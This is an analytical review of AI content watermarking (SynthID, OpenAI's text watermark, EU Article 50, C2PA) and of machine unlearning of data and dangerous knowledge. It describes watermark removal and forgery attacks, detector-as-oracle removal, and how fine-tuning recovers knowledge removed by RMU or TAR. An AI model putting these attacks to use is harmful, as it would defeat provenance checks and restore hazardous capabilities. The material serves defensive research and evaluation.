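In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible label from its AI content, though the invisible mark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*). Viewers now depend more on software to find the mark.

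### A detector that anyone can use

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its detector to the public as a separate website (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). People can upload a picture, video or audio file and check it for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Apple will follow, according to Simons (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

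A journalist can now use a detector to check a suspicious picture in seconds, but a forger can also use it to check whether an attempt to remove the watermark has worked. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a forger who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of producing at least one clean copy, but needs the detector to tell which copies are clean.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries to the detector. This should hinder attacks that need thousands of queries, but it won't stop someone who checks 60 pictures by hand.

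OpenAI has been more cautious with text. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out a plan to watermark text in response to European law. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark, textGrain, would reach eligible ChatGPT users in the European Union within weeks, and that business customers anywhere could switch it on in their own products. Only approved researchers and expert organisations may use the detector, although OpenAI's checker for images and audio remains public.

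OpenAI's stated reason is that the detector makes mistakes. At a setting meant to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

Light editing does far more damage. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. A drop this steep would make sense if replacing one token also changes the scores of the next few, as in Kirchenbauer's scheme. An attacker who can do this much damage with a few minutes of rewriting hardly needs a detector to confirm it, so keeping the detector private does more to prevent false accusations than to prevent removal of the watermark.

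Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, was "disappointed" that the public has no effective tools for checking text.

### How well SynthID lasts

Google's own tests suggest that the image watermark survives ordinary handling well. Gowal and colleagues tested the version meant for outside companies against 30 kinds of change, including compression, cropping, rotation and added noise. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. In the hardest category, which combined several changes at full strength, it found 98.06%, and the next best method in that category found 55.96%.

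Google chose these changes itself, and they resemble what happens to pictures online more than what a skilled attacker would do. The tests show that a screenshot or a filter is unlikely to destroy the watermark.

An example from outside the laboratory supports this. In 2026 a fake image of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread after he went into hospital. The watermark survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms, and it exposed the hoax, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. One success can't show how often SynthID works, though, because a fake that has lost its watermark isn't reported as a SynthID failure.

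Evidence about deliberate attacks is less clear. In April 2026 a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered the image watermark and to be able to strip it from AI pictures or add it to other works. Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered*, a report for The Verge, concluded "Kind of, but not really." The Verge did not test the tool, but judged that a novice could not casually use it to remove or insert marks. Google denied that the tool could "systematically remove" the watermark, according to AIChief. The developer and Google could both be right if the tool works on some pictures but not reliably.

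Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, presented at ICLR in 2026, studied a detector for SynthID's text watermark that averages the scores from all rounds of the tournament. They proved that this average is inherently vulnerable when the number of rounds increases, and used the weakness to defeat the watermark completely with only black-box access. The proof concerns that way of combining scores, so a detector that weighted the rounds differently might avoid the problem. It would still be exposed to paraphrasing, which removed every text watermark in the tests by Diaa and colleagues for about $10.

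### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the European market had until 2 December to comply (Brittney Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026).

A code of practice published in June 2026 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", in the words of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says no technique currently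 meets all four criteria.

A study of text marking by the European Commission (2026) defines "robust" partly as resilience to editing, which could mean anything from a spelling correction to a deliberate attack. The code goes a little further and calls for watermarks that are difficult to separate from the content, as Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. Companies must also test their watermarks and report the results. According to the law firm PLMJ, inviting outside experts to attack the watermarks is optional, and companies can use their own benchmarks until official ones exist.

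So the rules address deliberate removal without requiring a mark that survives it. The feasibility condition matters because an unremovable text watermark is probably impossible. The code also takes into account that some detectors are unreliable. PLMJ notes that the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists, which fits OpenAI's decision to limit access.

### Whether a removable watermark is worth having

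Goedecke argues that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove, because even a fairly weak model without a watermark can reword the text. He also thinks that companies would have to publish how their watermarks work to make them interoperable, and that this would ruin their security. This second argument is weaker, because a watermark with a secret key can have a public design, as SynthID's text version does. But paraphrasing can remove a watermark without the key, so his first argument still holds.

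Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, objects that the burden falls mostly on people who use AI properly. For example, Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that Anthropic's watermark marks text that Claude has only proofread, even though the law exempts such text. An honest writer who asks Claude to correct an essay may therefore end up with marked text, while a cheat who paraphrases a whole AI-written essay avoids the mark.

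A watermark can still be useful if most people never try to remove it. AIChief's account of the reverse-engineering dispute reports the view that SynthID is "not trying to be unbreakable" and only has to make misuse too much trouble for most people.

For pictures, this is persuasive as long as people read the results correctly. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, half of them AI-generated, and 60% of the AI-generated ones still have a readable mark. The detector finds those 300 and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, probably flags no more than one real photograph. Of the roughly 700 pictures without a readable mark, 200 are still AI-generated. A positive result is therefore close to proof that AI made or edited the picture, but a negative one only lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%. OpenAI likewise warns users of its image checker that finding no signal doesn't rule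 out AI, because the picture may come from an unsupported product or have lost its mark through editing.

The case for watermarking text is much weaker. Ordinary rewriting can remove the mark even when the writer doesn't mean to deceive anyone, and a false alarm can damage a student's record. Text watermarks suit uses where occasional mistakes matter little, such as filtering training data, but they are poor evidence against an individual.

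### Forgery and signed records

An attacker may also want to add a watermark. If people trust SynthID, a forged mark on a genuine photograph of a crime could persuade them that the photograph is fake. Some of this confusion can arise without forgery, because a real photograph retouched with AI can carry a genuine mark.

Making a watermark harder to remove doesn't prevent forgery and can make one kind easier. A mark that survives small edits also survives one that changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a chatbot's medical advice, so the altered advice still looks like the chatbot's own. The Commission's study therefore treats resistance to forgery as a separate requirement, under reliability.

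C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, handles forgery much better. The company or device that creates a file attaches a record of its origin and signs it with a private key, which a forger would not have. The signature covers a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, so changing even one pixel makes the check fail. (If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 affect the signature schemes in use, C2PA will need to replace them.)

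The signed record, however, is trivial to remove because it is metadata. Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip it by accident. A screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI uses both a signed record and a watermark for images, so that the watermark may remain when the record is gone.

Signed records can also change what the attacker has to do. A forger can defeat a label that marks a picture as fake by deleting it. If cameras sign genuine photographs instead, deleting the record gains the forger nothing, because the fake then looks like any other unsigned picture. To pass it off as genuine, the forger has to produce a valid signature, a kind of problem on which cryptography favours defenders. An attacker can still steal a key or point a signing camera at a fake picture on a screen. The method also works only if signed photographs become common enough that people distrust unsigned ones.

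## Unlearning: removing data or dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning reverses the roles in watermarking, because here the developer removes something and the attacker tries to bring it back.

Developers have two reasons for unlearning. One is to delete particular data, for example because patients have withdrawn permission to use their medical records. The deletion succeeds if the model ends up like one that never saw those records. The other reason is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from an open-weight model. That succeeds only if people who download the model can't easily recover the knowledge.

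### Exact deletion by retraining in parts

The surest way to delete data from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned model to come from the same probability distribution as a model trained without the deleted data.

Retraining from scratch meets this standard but costs about as much as the original training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe a cheaper method called SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

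1. Divide the data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each.
2. Within a shard, introduce the data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To classify an input, take a majority vote of the models.
4. To delete an example, go back to the copy saved just before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

Suppose a company has a million examples in 20 shards of 50,000, each with 50 slices of 1,000. Deleting one example affects one shard, so the company repeats at most a twentieth of the training. Each stage trains on all the slices so far, so later stages take more computation. On average, deleting an example at a random position means repeating about two-thirds of the shard's training, or about one-thirtieth of the computation needed for full retraining.

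The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight random deletions would affect about seven of the 20 shards, and 60 would affect about 19. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, 39 requests gave a speed-up of only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that drop to about two points, but SISA then can't delete any of the data used to train the starting model.

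SISA is poorly suited to language models. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the data would be much weaker than one trained on all of it, and the developer has to choose SISA before training starts.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning allows a small, proven difference from retraining. In the most common version, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

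and the same holds with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million. If an auditor's test raises an alarm on 10% of retrained models, it will raise one on at most about 11% of unlearned models, so the test is almost useless for telling them apart.

A typical method estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted data, shifts them by that amount and adds random noise to hide the remaining error. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods generally need more than the deleted data. Some need information about the retained data, and others depend on assumptions about how the developer trained the model.

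### Why the order of training matters

Most practical unlearning methods for large language models use only the data to be forgotten. The simplest is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on those examples, whereas training lowers it. Yu and colleagues proved that the result of gradient ascent can depend on the order in which the model learned its data, so a method that ignores this order can't reliably match retraining without the forgotten data.

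Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. One model learns dataset A and then dataset B, and another learns B and then A. Each stage fits its dataset while staying close to the previous weights, so the two models end up slightly different. Both then go through identical gradient ascent on the same data. If their weights first differ by Δ₀, then after t steps they differ by

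Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix, and M depends only on the data to be forgotten and the step size. Part of the difference between the two models grows with every step, because the more wrong a prediction already is, the harder gradient ascent pushes it away from the correct answer. If each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps. Eventually the models are too far apart for both to match the same retrained model.

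Gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs long enough, so the divergence between models would matter little if it appeared only then. Yu and colleagues therefore tested what happens early on, using Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, recall facts about invented authors, do school mathematics and refuse unsafe requests. The refusal training came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. The team then tried to make the models unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent and two gentler variants.

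The models diverged within a few steps. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In all but one combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest straight after learning. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy differed by at least 20 percentage points between training orders.

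The training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a separate test, a smaller model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then unlearned one. It lost both wordings under two of the six training orders, but kept the other wording under the remaining four.

One objection to the theorem is that retraining also depends on order, so each model should have its own retrained counterpart. The main experiments largely avoid this problem because all four models share one reference: without the refusal stage, each has the same three stages in the same order.

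The theorem doesn't cover certified methods, methods that use the remaining data, or those such as SISA that prepare for deletion during training. A developer who has only the finished model and the data to be forgotten is therefore at a structural disadvantage. A developer who kept the remaining data, or a copy of the model from before the relevant training stage, can avoid this disadvantage by paying for more training.

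### What deserves the name

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that only the first goal, deleting specified data, should be called unlearning. In their example, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission and later has to delete them. Many tests would count the deletion as a success if the model stopped answering the questions in that dataset, even if it kept the general skill it had gained from that data. But a model retrained without the solutions might still answer some of those questions using what it learned from other sources, so a score of zero can be a sign of failure.

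Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoned data, even when they had all the poisoned examples. A developer who finds the documents behind a backdoor therefore can't count on unlearning to remove it.

Yoon and colleagues argue that the goal stays the same even if retraining a leading model for comparison is too expensive. Researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the data was added, and explain what it stands for. Otherwise, they should claim only that the model no longer reveals the material.

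This answer is convincing for legal deletion, where the claim is about which data shaped the model. It matters less for dangerous knowledge, because a model retrained without certain documents might still work out the same facts from others. The developer needs to know how hard it would be for an attacker to recover the knowledge. The boundary of that knowledge is also vague. Rando and colleagues note that a developer may want a model to know nothing about biological weapons but a great deal about virology.

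### WMDP and RMU

The best-known test of dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and co-authors released in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover subjects close to weapons development without giving weapons instructions.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

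Li and co-authors also introduced a removal method called RMU, short for "representation misdirection for unlearning". It scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text and leaves them almost unchanged on other text. In simplified form, it minimises

‖h(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

In this formula, h is the edited model's activations at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets the strength of the push, and α sets the weight given to preserving other abilities. RMU reduced one open-weight model's biology score from about 64% to 31%, with little effect on a test of general knowledge.

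### How quickly the knowledge came back

RMU looked much weaker once researchers fine-tuned the models. Jakub Łucki and co-authors reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous knowledge. The examples contained no biology, so the biology knowledge they restored must still have been in the weights. Shengyuan Hu and co-authors found that a small amount of loosely related text could also restore supposedly forgotten material. In 2025, Zora Che and co-authors reported that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods.

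Later tests had similar results. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make a Llama model unlearn the biology in WMDP. None of the well-known methods it tested stopped the model from relearning the material when the attacker chose the fine-tuning settings carefully.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Two models trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. But when the models judged possible answers one at a time, from a list that included the right one, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. A test that only asks direct questions would have missed nearly all of this knowledge.

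They also tried to remove a skill, Perl programming, without damaging related ones. When they used RMU to edit every layer of the model, it lost the skill too abruptly to control. In one run, the share of problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Editing a single layer made the decline smoother, and all five attempts removed at least half the skill while keeping damage to other abilities within the limits. But training on eight examples was enough to restore at least half of what each model had lost.

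The file format can also mislead a developer about the effect of unlearning. Developers usually train a model with precise numbers and then round them for release. In the rounded format, a weight of about 0.0123 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so rounding erases any change smaller than half a step. In two of Proud and Fram's experiments, the measured effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the rounded copy. Rounding also erased much of the effect of the gentlest recovery attacks, but it is no defence because stronger attacks kept almost all of theirs.

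### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Some developers try to make the removal last by rehearsing the attack. Rishub Tamirisa and co-authors introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. In each round, the computer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. In outline, it solves

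min over θ of E[ harm(attack(θ)) ] + λ × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where θ is the model's weights, λ sets the balance between the two aims, and E is an average over simulated attacks. This resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, except that the attacker changes the model instead of the image.

Unlearning is much harder to test against fine-tuning than against adversarial inputs. Rando and colleagues note that a model may have a thousand times as many weights as an input has values, and that fine-tuning has many more settings to choose. If a designer's simulated attack fails, the cause may be poor settings rather than a strong defence.

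Xiangyu Qi and co-authors re-examined TAR in 2024 and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning could defeat it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and the one by Che and co-authors both found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Papers proposing such defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the best result under outside testing at only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

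A defence can also fail without any fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests and to keep refusing after an attack. With TAR, attacks that need little compute and no further training raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 5% to 26% on one benchmark. With SEAM, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, the share rose from 2% to 73%. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 attempts worked. The same attacks succeeded on 85% of requests without either defence, so TAR did help, but it left dangerous knowledge in the model that an attacker could find.

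Proud and Fram found a similar weakness in training against one kind of attack. Their training preserved at least 89% of refusals under that attack, while ordinary refusal training preserved none. But all the models stopped refusing most requests within eight steps of fine-tuning.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This strong filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and had no visible effect on unrelated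 abilities.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted learning the material, and lasted more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly defeated circuit breakers, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material much as RMU does. This is what we would expect if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and the models with circuit breakers only hid it.

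Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and access to the passage. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from many sources.

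Filtering also comes too late for a model that already exists. In 2025 Bruce Lee and co-authors proposed distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an unlearned one. Unlearning may leave the knowledge in the old weights, but if the outputs no longer show it, the new model can't copy it. In some settings, distillation made the new model about as resistant as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work used models with no more than 500 million parameters and tested at most 500 steps of fine-tuning.

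### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow relearning?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring how much information a model holds about a subject can't by itself show how long the model would take to learn that subject.

Models with different weights can give exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b. The output is 1 if both weights are 1, and also if a is 10 and b is 0.1. A small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second model therefore learns about fifty times as fast, but testing the two models' outputs would not reveal the difference. Rosati and colleagues also construct a model that holds no information about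 its target but learns the target in a single step.

They then rewrote the weights of the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its outputs, and fine-tuned it on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
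| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance came from how its weights happened to be written. Their data don't fully support this. On new questions, which test knowledge better, rewriting the weights reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 points to 6, and three runs are too few to measure the remaining gap precisely. Their short test on exam questions also differs from 10,000 training steps on scientific text. Still, the rewriting needed no extra data or training, so the original result overstated how much work an attacker would need.

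A month later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported a way to make relearning slower. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data. Throughout training, they followed every 50 ordinary steps with one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, to make the model worse at medicine.

The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

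| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering individual medical tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression multiplied the necessary fine-tuning by three in the smallest model and by twenty in the largest, with little loss of general ability. If the multiple kept growing with model size, it would favour the defender. But the largest model is small by current standards, and the team pretrained each model only once. Glarou and Jaggi also acknowledge that all these amounts of fine-tuning are small; two million tokens is roughly 16 books.

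Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens here but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions. Comparing the number of tokens that defences withstand is therefore of little use unless the test is the same.

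### The ceiling on protection

Anyone who has the weights can do whatever the developer could have done with them, including training the model on the missing material. The cost of recovering the knowledge therefore can't exceed

cost of obtaining the missing data + cost of training on it

Even making a model extremely hard to teach wouldn't overcome this limit for long. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. The attacker can also start from another open-weight model whose developer removed nothing. This disadvantage is structural. It follows from releasing the weights and doesn't depend on any theorem or cryptographic assumption.

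Methods that edit a finished model fall far short of the best achievable result. An attacker who needs only ten unrelated examples to recover the removed knowledge spends almost nothing on data or computing. Most of this gap looks temporary, because data filtering and distillation already do better.

Filtering comes much closer, mainly because the attacker has to supply the missing data. The long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. By contrast, the paper reports that creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and it suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. Even if suppression made the training twenty times longer, computing would cost only about $2,000. Slower relearning therefore adds little protection unless it also forces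 the attacker to find more or better data.

The difficulty of obtaining data varies greatly with the subject. The filtered documents came largely from the public web, so an attacker can look for them there, although it may take an expert to find the useful ones. Knowledge that few people have written down would be much harder to replace. An attacker may not need a full dataset, since a filtered model can use a document placed in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue, however, that someone who already has the document can read it without the model's help.

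A developer who keeps a model's weights private can repeat the unlearning after the model is fine-tuned, which isn't possible for a copy that an attacker has already downloaded. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method called K-FADE, which doesn't resist full fine-tuning either. But a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers can reapply the K-FADE edit after each customer finishes. In tests on WMDP, reapplying the edit preserved the unlearning, and it worked much better with K-FADE than with the methods used for comparison.
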